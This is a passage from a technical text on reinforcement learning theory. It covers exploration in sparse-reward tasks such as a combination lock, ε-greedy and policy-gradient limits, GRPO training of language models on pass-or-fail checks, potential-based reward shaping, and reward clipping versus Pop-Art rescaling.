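Q-learning's convergence guarantee still holds here, because random play tries every action at every step infinitely often. But if the table starts at zero, every target is zero until the first success, so the table doesn't change before then. The first success changes only the entry for step 20. The agent then has to reach step 20 again by chance before the entry for step 19 changes, then reach step 19 before the entry for step 18 changes, and so on back to the start. If it follows positive entries and chooses at random between zeros, this takes about 2.1 million episodes, half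 of them after the first success.

An agent that seeks out untried actions does far better. Each failed episode identifies one of only 20 wrong actions, so the agent opens the lock in 21 episodes at most and 11 on average. When transitions are random, the agent has to repeat its trials, but optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 still need only a polynomial number of steps.

Q-learning can explore in this way too. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) starts every estimate at H, the highest possible return in an episode of H steps, and adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action. The algorithm's regret after T steps is at most of order √(H⁴SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The paper contrasts this with ordinary Q-learning on a lock that needs one particular action at each of the first H/2 steps and then gives a reward of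 1 on every remaining step. If Q-learning starts its estimates at zero and mostly chooses greedily, it needs at least on the order of A^(H/2) episodes to solve the lock.

The fast agent relies on observing its progress through the lock. If it observed only the final reward, the lock would be a bandit with 1,048,576 options, and trying them one by one would take about 524,000 episodes on average. No algorithm could improve on that average without prior knowledge of the code.

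### Initial values and action penalties

In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved that Q-learning without prior knowledge can reach a goal in tractable time if actions have predictable results and the reward or the initial values are changed in a simple way. Researchers had previously thought that this often took exponential time.

The change to the reward is to charge the agent 1 for every action instead of paying it 1 at the goal. A companion paper, *Exploration with and without a Map*, sets out the algorithm. All estimates start at zero, and after each action the agent sets

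$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow -1 + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b).$$

The true values are negative, so the initial zeros are optimistic. Once the agent has tried an action, that action's estimate falls to −1 or below, and any untried action in the same state looks better. The agent therefore explores without any random choices. If it can get from any of the n states to any other, it reaches the goal within O(n³) steps.

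The two rewards rank routes in the same way. If the goal is d steps away, the goal reward is worth γ^(d−1), while the penalties are worth

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma} = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{d-1}.$$

The second value is a shifted and rescaled version of the first. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it reduces learning time from exponential to cubic, because the table's initial values stay at zero when the rewards shift. Keeping the goal reward and starting the table at high values works for the same reason.

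Action penalties can go wrong when the agent can end an episode early. In the twenty-step lock, a wrong first action incurs a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, while opening the lock incurs a total penalty of 20 before discounting. If penalties are the only rewards, the best policy is to fail immediately. The equivalence above assumes that an episode ends only at the goal, so designers who use penalties have to check this.

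Cubic growth in the number of steps is unavoidable in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons describe a world of n states in which any agent that starts without knowing the layout can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,330 for 20 states. But an agent that remembers a map can do much better in some other worlds. In one with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while an agent that uses its map to return to unexplored actions needs at most 3,974.

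Randomness weakens these results, because a greedy agent may abandon a good action after an unlucky outcome. In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and DeJong (2005) prove that with optimistic initial values and a small enough constant step size, estimates are unlikely to fall far below the true values. This result supports greedy exploration but does not bound the time it takes.

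They also ran Q-learning on a chain with a reward of 10 at one end and an easier reward of 1 at the other. Agents with low initial values quickly settled on the smaller reward and took longer to find the better policy than purely random exploration did. Optimistic agents, which start with high values, learned faster, and their advantage grew exponentially with the length of the chain. On a task with only one goal, however, agents with low but nonzero initial values beat the optimistic ones, which spent time lowering their estimates.

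Learning was also faster with a constant step size of 0.05 than with step sizes that shrank just quickly enough to meet the classical convergence conditions.

### The cost of ε-greedy exploration

Many practical agents use ε-greedy exploration, picking a random action with probability ε and otherwise taking the one that looks best. In a bandit, this increases regret only moderately, with growth of T^(2/3) instead of √T. In the lock, it can be even worse than random play. If the agent currently prefers the wrong action at every step, it takes each right action with probability ε/2. For ε = 0.1, it opens the lock about once in 10^26 episodes.

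ε-greedy agents nevertheless learn many tasks well. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain the difference with a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap. Let π be the policy that always takes the best-looking action, and π_exp the policy that the agent actually runs, with its random choices included. For a problem with a finite table of states and actions, the gap is

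$$\alpha = \sup_{\pi',\; c \ge 1} \; \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where π′ can be any policy and c must be large enough that, at every step h and for every state-action pair,

$$\mu_h^{\pi'}(s,a) \le c\,\mu_h^{\pi_{\rm exp}}(s,a), \qquad \mu_h^{\pi}(s,a) \le c\,\mu_h^{\pi_{\rm exp}}(s,a).$$

Here μ_h is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h. The numerator measures how much the alternative policy improves the value, and c measures how rarely exploration produces the experience needed to discover that improvement. If exploration visits every state-action pair at least a quarter as often as π and π′ do, then c = 4 and the gap is half the improvement in value.

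The only better policy for the lock is the one that opens it. An agent that prefers the wrong action everywhere reaches the last right action with probability (ε/2)^20, so c = (2/ε)^20 and α = (ε/2)^10. For ε = 0.1, α is about 10^(−13).

Dann and colleagues prove that an ε-greedy agent spends at most on the order of H²d/α² episodes on poor policies, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of the problem, and in the tabular case it is at most the number of state-action pairs. They also construct problems in which the agent must spend at least on the order of S/α² episodes on policies whose value is more than 1/16 below the best, so the dependence on 1/α² is unavoidable for this kind of exploration. In the lock, 1/α² is about 10^26, consistent with the direct calculation.

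The definition also explains the successes, because the alternative policy π′ doesn't have to be the best one. A small improvement that exploration often reaches can give a larger gap than a big improvement that it rarely reaches. Intermediate rewards that lead towards the goal can therefore help.

Exploration is also easy if the agent's actions barely affect which state comes next. Suppose the probability of each next state differs by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H between any two actions, where H is the episode length. An ε-greedy agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 then has a gap of at least 0.13 times its policy's shortfall, for any H. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies related properties under which even purely random exploration works, and connects them to standard test problems.

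A guarantee that holds only in the limit can be of little use in the worst case. Dann and colleagues prove that a suitably tuned ε-greedy agent has regret of order T^((H+1)/(H+2)) on any problem of this type, where T is now the number of episodes. Regret per episode therefore tends to zero, but for H = 20 the bound on it falls only as 1/T^(1/22), so halving the bound takes about four million times as many episodes.

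### Finding a reward and measuring it

The lock is hard to explore, but it poses almost no statistical difficulty. It has no noise, so one visit to a state-action pair reveals its reward and next state. By contrast, in the previous section's heavy-tailed bandit, the learner could try any option from the start but needed thousands of tries to tell the options apart.

Sparse rewards can reduce the number of samples an agent needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits* (Erez, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sees a description of a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward. An example is an image classifier that learns only whether its chosen label was right. With 1,000 possible labels, 999 earn nothing for any given image.

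Earlier algorithms needed on the order of A/ε² samples to find a policy within ε of the best in a given set, where A is the number of actions and ε is now the acceptable error. (Both this figure and the next leave out a factor for the size of the set.) If the rewards for all actions in each situation add up to at most s, Erez and colleagues reduce this to

$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{A}{\varepsilon},$$

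apart from logarithms, and prove that no algorithm can do better. With 1,000 labels, s = 1 and an error of 0.01, the number falls from 10 million to 110,000.

The saving is possible because a reward that is almost always zero varies little, and the algorithm spreads its choices so that its estimates for all policies have low variance. This works because each decision is a single step, so every label is always available, whereas in the lock the last action becomes available only after 19 correct ones. The saving also applies only to finding a good policy. An agent that must earn reward while it learns still has regret of order √(AT) in general.

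### Reward per step or reward in total

Theorists scale rewards in two ways, which differ greatly when the only reward comes at the end of an episode. The more common convention limits each step's reward to between 0 and 1, so an episode of H steps can have a total reward of up to H. Theorists often divide by H to compare tasks of different lengths, which limits each step's reward to 1/H. The other convention limits only the episode's total reward to 1, so a single step can provide all of it.

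Under the first convention, opening the lock earns 1 out of a possible 20, so the best policy is worth 0.05 after division by H. A guarantee of coming within 0.1 of the best value is then useless, because a policy that never opens the lock satisfies it. Under the second convention, the best policy is worth 1, and a policy must open the lock at least 90% of the time to meet the same guarantee.

In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) therefore regard the first convention as too strong for sparse rewards. Under the second, older results depended on H². For some of the best algorithms, the upper bound on the number of episodes became SAH²/ε², while the known lower bound was only SA/ε². In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that some polynomial dependence on H was unavoidable.

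*Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) removed H from the leading term of the regret bound but left it in the smaller terms. Wang and colleagues then disproved the conjecture with an algorithm whose required number of episodes grows only with powers of log H.

Their algorithm evaluates a large set of candidate policies, chosen so that at least one is nearly optimal in any MDP of the given size. Because running each policy separately would take far too long, the algorithm records every transition it sees and combines unused records into simulated episodes for other policies. It runs a policy in the real environment only if the records too often lack a transition needed to simulate it. Each such run probably adds data on state-action pairs that earlier policies rarely visited, which limits the number of runs.

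In exchange, the bound depends heavily on everything except H. For the lock, with 21 states, two actions and an error of 0.1, it exceeds 60 billion episodes even without logarithmic factors, far more than random play needs. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2021) improved the regret bound over K episodes to the order of √(SAK) + S²A, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This corresponds to roughly 13,000 episodes for the lock if the hidden constants are 1.

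In the worst case, a single reward at the end of an episode is therefore not much harder to learn from than the same total spread over the episode, provided the agent explores well and the number of states is fixed. A longer combination lock has more states, so it still takes more experience to learn. The results are most useful when a few states recur many times, as when an operator runs the two-state machine for a thousand days.

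### When the gradient vanishes

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, without a table of values. They increase the probability of actions in proportion to the return that followed. If J(θ) is the expected return of a policy with parameters θ, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G \sum_h \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h) \Big].$$

An episode with return G = 0 adds nothing to this average, so in the lock the estimated gradient is exactly zero until the agent first succeeds.

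The exact gradient is hardly more useful. Suppose the policy has one parameter for each step and takes the right action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 this probability is 0.5, and each component of the gradient is 1/2^21, or about 0.0000005. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent would need about 237,000 updates to raise each probability from 0.5 to 0.9, even using the exact gradient.

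With the same step size, the first success adds 0.5 to every parameter, which raises the chance of opening the lock from one in 1,048,576 to about one in 13,000. A second success raises it to about one in 1,050, so nearly all the training time is spent waiting for the first success.

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade and colleagues analyse a chain of states with four actions, only one of which moves towards the reward. They prove that if a policy gives that action a probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain. Many of the higher derivatives are also exponentially small, so an optimiser that also uses curvature would not escape easily. The policy is still far from optimal, even though a near-zero gradient usually suggests that training has converged.

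*Curious Explorer* (2021) runs a test on a similar chain, in which every wrong action moves the agent one step back. It calls a chain of depth 5 very easy and chains of depth 10 and 20 hard, and cites Agarwal and colleagues for the fact that gradients estimated from random exploration will be zero in deep chains.

Changing where episodes start can solve the problem without changing the reward. If each episode begins at a random step of the lock, one in 20 begins at the last step, where a random action succeeds half the time. Across all starting steps, random play succeeds in about 5% of episodes, and the agent can learn the last steps first. Agarwal and colleagues prove convergence under a similar condition, that the starting states cover the states a good policy visits. Many real tasks don't allow this, since a developer may be unable to place an agent near a solution that nobody has found.

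Sparse rewards cause further problems in deep reinforcement learning. *ETGL-DDPG* (Futuhi, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) examines three of these in DDPG, an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm. DDPG explores by adding random noise to each action, which rarely produces a long movement in one direction. It learns from a random sample of stored experience, which seldom includes a success, and each update passes the reward back by only one step.

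This version of DDPG searches the stored experience for a route to rarely visited areas, keeps successful episodes in a separate store and uses the return from the rest of the episode in its updates. It outperformed ordinary DDPG in all the sparse-reward environments tested. The paper also proves that the search needs only a polynomial number of samples under certain conditions, but one of these limits the search tree to very few nodes, about five for a million state-action pairs.

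### Language models and pass-or-fail checks

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, given after the model has written the whole answer.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the task resembles a lock with hundreds or thousands of steps. Unlike with a lock, many different answers may pass, which makes success more likely. But the state is also all the text so far, so two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. With two tokens to choose from and 20 steps, there are already over a million possible states, and an exploration bound that is polynomial in the number of states is too large to be useful.

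Training is possible because the model does not start from random play. If it chooses the right action at each of 20 steps with probability 0.9, it succeeds 12% of the time. At 0.7 it succeeds 0.08% of the time, and at 0.5 about once in a million attempts. A modest difference in the starting model can therefore determine whether training receives any signal.

Group-relative methods make this dependence easy to calculate. The best known is GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives answer i, with reward r_i, the score

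$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer in 16 passes, it scores about 3.87 and each failure scores −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the group provides no reward gradient. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator avoids division by zero.)

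| Chance that one answer passes | Average number of answers until the first pass | Groups of 16 with both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.997% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.16% |

A larger group is more likely to contain a pass, but it doesn't reduce the average number of answers needed per pass. At a pass rate of 0.001, about 64% of groups of 1,024 answers contain a pass, and the model still writes 1,000 answers per pass on average. A developer can also drop groups with no passes and move on to other questions. This saves computation on the update, but the model learns nothing directly from the hard question.

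The model may still learn indirectly, because all questions share the same parameters. If practice on easier questions raises the pass rate on a hard one from 0.001 to 0.01, the share of useful groups rises from 1.6% to 15%. The initial pass rate on a question is therefore not a fixed limit on what training can achieve. Training on gradually harder questions can help in the same way as random starting steps in the lock example.

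In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study a learner that can draw samples from a starting model. The model's coverage is how much probability it gives to near-optimal answers. They prove that poor coverage sets a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm in their framework, though not on the amount of reward data it needs. An algorithm might be able to work out from a few checked answers what a good one looks like, but it still has to produce one. If the model produces a good answer with probability 0.000001, drawing one takes about a million samples.

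### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training should raise pass@1 in either case. If it adds abilities, it should also raise pass@k for large k, even though the starting model gets just as many attempts.

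In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in the models they tested. Trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but their starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts increased. The starting models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly sharpened existing abilities and also narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

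Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1, and training raises the first probability to 1 but lowers the second to 0. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the starting model solves each problem 99.9% of the time, while the trained model solves only the first. Group-relative training can produce this pattern if early successes on one problem reinforce methods that fail on the other.

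Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. A KL penalty limited how far it moved from a reference model, which they periodically replaced. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But on some mathematics benchmarks, pass@k for large k stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict, while on some less familiar puzzles it kept rising with further training.

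The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on the task and the length of training. Pass@k is also an imperfect test of ability, because a model can guess the right answer. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that guesses uniformly has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the hardest solved problems and found that most had at least one valid solution.

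Conversely, no practical number of attempts can show that an ability is absent. A language model that samples from all possible tokens gives every answer some positive probability, so strictly speaking, training can only make the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. But raising a success rate from one in a million to 90% means that users usually see a solution they would otherwise almost never see. Learning to open the twenty-step lock consists entirely of this kind of increase.

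## Shaping and clipping the reward

Reward shaping adds small rewards on the way to a distant goal, so that an agent can start learning before it first succeeds. Clipping replaces any reward beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself, which helps when rewards vary widely in size. Either method can change which policy is best.

### A bonus for every step forward

Suppose a corridor leads to a goal 12 steps away. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.99, so walking straight there is worth 10 × 0.99^11, or about 8.95. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth

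$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3.$$

Walking straight to the goal is now worth 20.3, including bonuses. Even next to the goal, the agent does better by turning back, because entering is worth 11 while repeatedly stepping away and back forever is worth 49.7. The best policy for the new reward therefore never reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, the same loop is worth only 5.3 and the best policy walks to the goal, so a designer might not notice the flaw until someone raises the discount factor.

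Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus for heading towards the goal and received no penalty for heading away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the bonus on about half of each circle. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

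### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Discounting these bonuses and adding them up over a run gives

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

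Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After N steps the only other term left is γ^N Φ(s_N), which shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. The agent's actions do not affect where it starts, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount:

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s).$$

Policies keep the same ranking and the same differences in value. A policy whose value is within 0.1 of the best in the shaped task is also within 0.1 of the best in the original task.

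If the potential in the corridor is the number of steps the agent has advanced from the start, the first step forward earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Stepping back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so going back and forth earns nothing however often the agent repeats it.

With infinitely many states, the leftover term may not vanish. The stopping problem with r(n) = 0.9^(−n) · n/(n+1) and γ = 0.9 has optimal values 0.9^(−n), a seemingly ideal potential. Shaping with this potential adds 0 to the reward for continuing and −0.9^(−n) to the reward for stopping in state n, which is −1 when discounted to the start. A plan to stop in state n is then worth −1/(n+1) instead of n/(n+1). Never stopping is still worth 0, so it becomes the best policy.

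### Which other bonuses are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without the potential-based form makes a suboptimal policy look best in some tasks. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea for undiscounted tasks, where the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero. If the sum is positive, the agent can gain reward by repeating the loop, and if it is negative, the bonuses can discourage the agent from taking a loop that the original task rewards. When every loop adds up to zero, all routes between two states earn the same total bonus. We can then define a state's potential as the total bonus earned in reaching it from a fixed starting state, so each bonus is the difference between two states' potentials.

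The converse applies to bonuses that must be safe for any transitions and original rewards. In a particular task, other changes can also be safe. For the two-state machine with γ = 0.9, cutting the reward for full speed from 1 to 0.5 leaves gentle running as the best policy, although no potential produces that change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Designers can seldom use these task-specific changes, because checking that one is safe usually requires knowing a good deal about which actions are best.

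### Where an episode ends

If an episode stops after N steps, the bonuses add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), and the agent's actions can affect the first term. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One action leads to a goal with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another to a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. After shaping, the first action yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the worse goal has the higher return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

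The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends. This includes episodes cut short by a time limit, so a state's potential may be 0 in one episode and its usual value in another. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the last step, but then the potentials of the states just before the goals cause the same problem.

With this rule, the agent earns 10 − 11 = −1 for the last step in the corridor, because it enters the goal from a state with a potential of 11. Standing still earns 0.99 × 11 − 11 = −0.11 on every step, which adds up to −11 after discounting, so entering is still better by 10. This result depends on the factor γ in the bonus. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which Grześ warns can change the best policy, standing still earns 0 and entering the goal still earns −1. The best policy then stops one step short of the goal.

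The same condition explains why action penalties can backfire in the combination lock. A penalty of 1 per action is a potential-based bonus in which every state has potential 1/(1−γ), because γΦ − Φ = −1. But the penalty for the last action is also only 1, as if the final state had that potential too. This leaves an extra γ^N/(1−γ) in the return of an episode with N actions. The extra term is larger when the episode ends sooner, so in the lock it rewards the agent for failing immediately.

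### The same best policy at a different speed

Shaping can leave the best policy alone and still make it much easier or harder to find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why. Compare a Q-learning agent that receives the bonuses with one that receives no bonuses but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry of its table. The target for the first agent is

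$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_b Q(s',b) = r + \gamma\max_b\big[Q(s',b) + \Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s).$$

The right-hand side is the second agent's target minus Φ(s), so the two tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents rank the actions identically. Wiewiora proves that they also behave identically under a broad class of exploration rules. Choosing a potential is therefore a way of choosing initial values. Q-learning converges from any initial values but can take far longer from bad ones.

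In the twenty-step lock without discounting, every step has an optimal value of 1. If the potential is 1 at each step and 0 at the end of the episode, a wrong action earns −1 and a right action earns 0. The last right action also earns 0, because its bonus of −1 cancels the reward of 1. A greedy agent that starts with a table of zeros and breaks ties at random never repeats a mistake, so it opens the lock as quickly as the agent that seeks out untried actions.

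If each step instead has a potential of −1, opening the lock is worth 2 and failing is worth 1, so the best policy has not changed and the theorem holds. But a wrong action now earns a bonus of 1 immediately, while the right one earns nothing until later, so a greedy agent that starts with a wrong action will repeat it forever.

The two potentials differ only by a constant within the lock. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show more generally that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial table and the task's own rewards. They derive how adding a constant to a potential can improve it without changing how it ranks states.

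As Klassen notes, the optimal values make an ideal potential, because all the optimal values of the shaped task are then zero. A designer who knew them would not need learning, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. For a grid world in which moves succeed about 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of -1, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. An estimate like this can mislead the agent in a maze, where a dead end close to the goal gets a high potential. The agent then has to visit the dead end often enough to lower its estimates.

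Shaping helps less when an agent already explores well. Dai replaces the diameter in the analysis of UCRL2 with the maximum expected hitting cost, which measures how much reward an agent gives up in getting from one state to another. Potential-based shaping can change this quantity by a factor of at most two, so it can improve or worsen the resulting regret bound only modestly. Grześ examines R-max, another optimistic algorithm, which plans with a learned model and treats unfamiliar states as highly rewarding. The potentials of familiar states don't affect how R-max explores, because its planning already accounts for them, but those of unfamiliar states can direct the agent to the most promising ones first. R-max stays optimistic as long as the potentials of unfamiliar states are not negative.

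### What clipping does to a reward

Suppose one action always earns 1 and another earns 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The second action is better, with an average reward of 10 rather than 1. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 reduces its average to 0.1 and leaves the first action's average at 1. Q-learning would then converge to the wrong action, and more data would make this error more likely.

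Dividing both rewards by 100 would have kept their order. Clipping, unlike division, shrinks large rewards but leaves small ones unchanged. It does no harm if every reward already lies within the limits, or if all nonzero rewards are positive and equal, because then it only divides them by a constant. If all nonzero rewards are greater than 1, the agent learns to score as often as possible, regardless of how much each score is worth.

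Clipping became common with the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. The first version, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), played seven games whose scores differed greatly in scale. During training, its developers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and they acknowledged that the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. The better-known 2015 version clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), clipping let the developers use the same learning rate and other settings for every game, but made a reward of 1 look the same as a reward of 1,000.

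The effect of clipping depends on the game. In Pong each point is worth 1 or −1, so clipping changes nothing. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but after clipping it earns the same reward as eating a small pellet. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) uses bowling as an example. If an episode were a single throw, clipping would make knocking down one pin as good as knocking down all ten.

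Clipping also hides rare disasters. A third setting for the factory machine might earn 1 on 99% of days and −10,000 on the rest, for an average of about −99. Clipping raises this average to 0.98, higher than the 0.8 for gentle running. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers clipping acceptable in many Atari experiments, but warns that it can hide important trade-offs in areas such as healthcare and drone control.

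### Rescaling instead of clipping

Developers clip rewards because neural networks are sensitive to the scale of the rewards they learn from. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) points out that doubling the learning targets roughly quadruples the updates to a network's lower layers, because each update multiplies the error by the top layer's weights, and both double. By the same reasoning, rewards a thousand times larger can lead to updates a million times larger, so a learning rate that suits one game can be useless in another.

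Their alternative, Pop-Art, adjusts the scale during training. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and the network learns the normalised value n(s), from which the agent recovers the real value as

$$V(s) = \mu + \sigma\, n(s).$$

Changing μ and σ would normally disturb every estimate the network has already learned. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for some state when μ = 0 and σ = 10, so the state's value is 5. If a run of large rewards raises μ to 50 and σ to 100, the same output would mean a value of 100. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same moment, so that the output becomes −0.45 and the value is still 5. The adjustment is exact for every state at once. The method also limits how extreme a normalised target can be. If each new target has a weight of β in the running statistics, no normalised target exceeds

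$$\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$$

in size, which is about 100 for β = 0.0001, whatever the rewards are. Since Pop-Art changes only the scale on which the network learns, the agent still pursues the original reward.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with an improved version of DQN. The typical size of an update varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, by almost four with clipping and by less than two with Pop-Art (leaving out the most extreme 5% of games). Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games. Relative to human performance, its scores were higher by 34% on average but by only 0.4% in the median game, so large gains on a few games account for most of the difference.

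The agents also played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent's strategy was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Even with the true rewards, discounting meant the agent was not trained to maximize its total score.

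Later evidence is mixed. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared clipping with Pop-Art in an agent that learns a policy and a value function together. Raw rewards gave very poor results. Clipping did clearly better than Pop-Art overall, but Pop-Art did much better on several games, such as Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck. Hessel and colleagues suggest that scoring often is a good strategy in many Atari games. On 28 simulated control tasks, an agent with Pop-Art and several other adaptive parts did much better than one with the usual Atari settings. The rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping would not change them and the result is not evidence against it. *DNA* (2022) found no advantage in clipping over normalising rewards for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, or for its own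 variant of PPO.

Pohlen and colleagues instead compress the values with a function that behaves much like a square root:

$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\big) + 0.01z.$$

At each update, the agent converts its value estimate for the next state back to the original scale, adds the reward and compresses the result. This provably preserves the best policy if rewards and transitions are not random. Otherwise, the agent averages compressed values, so rare large rewards count for too little. The table compares the methods on one-step choices.

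| Treatment | Always 1 | 100 with probability 0.1 | 100 with probability 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Division by 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Compression with h | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With compression, an agent chooses correctly in the original example, but when the probability is 0.04 it prefers a certain reward of 1 to a gamble that averages 4. An agent that combined compression with human demonstrations and other changes beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. Atari games have little randomness of their own, so they are a favourable test of compression.

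### Fixed and rising limits

The truncated mean for heavy-tailed rewards also discards large rewards, but its limit rises as data accumulates. For the action that earns 100 with probability 0.1, the average squared reward is 1,000. With δ = 0.01, the limit passes 100 at the 47th try, so rewards of 100 count as 0 before that try and in full from then on. These omissions lower the estimate by 0.46 on average after 1,000 tries and by 0.0046 after 100,000. If rewards are instead clipped at a fixed limit of 1, the estimate tends to 0.1 rather than the true mean of 10, and more data does not reduce the error of 9.9.

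Zhuang and Sui describe the rising limit in their deep Q-learning method as an adaptive version of clipping. They note that clipping is meant to stabilise a neural network, while truncation is meant to estimate an average accurately, and they leave open whether a deeper connection exists. A rising limit eventually lets even the largest rewards through, so it does not keep updates to one scale. Pop-Art does control the scale, but it relies on a running standard deviation. If the rewards have infinite variance, the standard deviation does not converge, and a single extreme reward can shrink the normalised differences between all the others.

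## When a wrong reward ranks policies wrongly

Clipping, a careless bonus or a typing mistake can give an agent a proxy reward that differs from the true one, but the difference does not always matter. For the two-state machine, typing 0.7 instead of 0.8 as the reward for gentle running did no harm, while typing 0.6 made the agent choose full speed. How much harm an error can do depends on whether it is small everywhere or only on average, and on which policies the agent can choose from.

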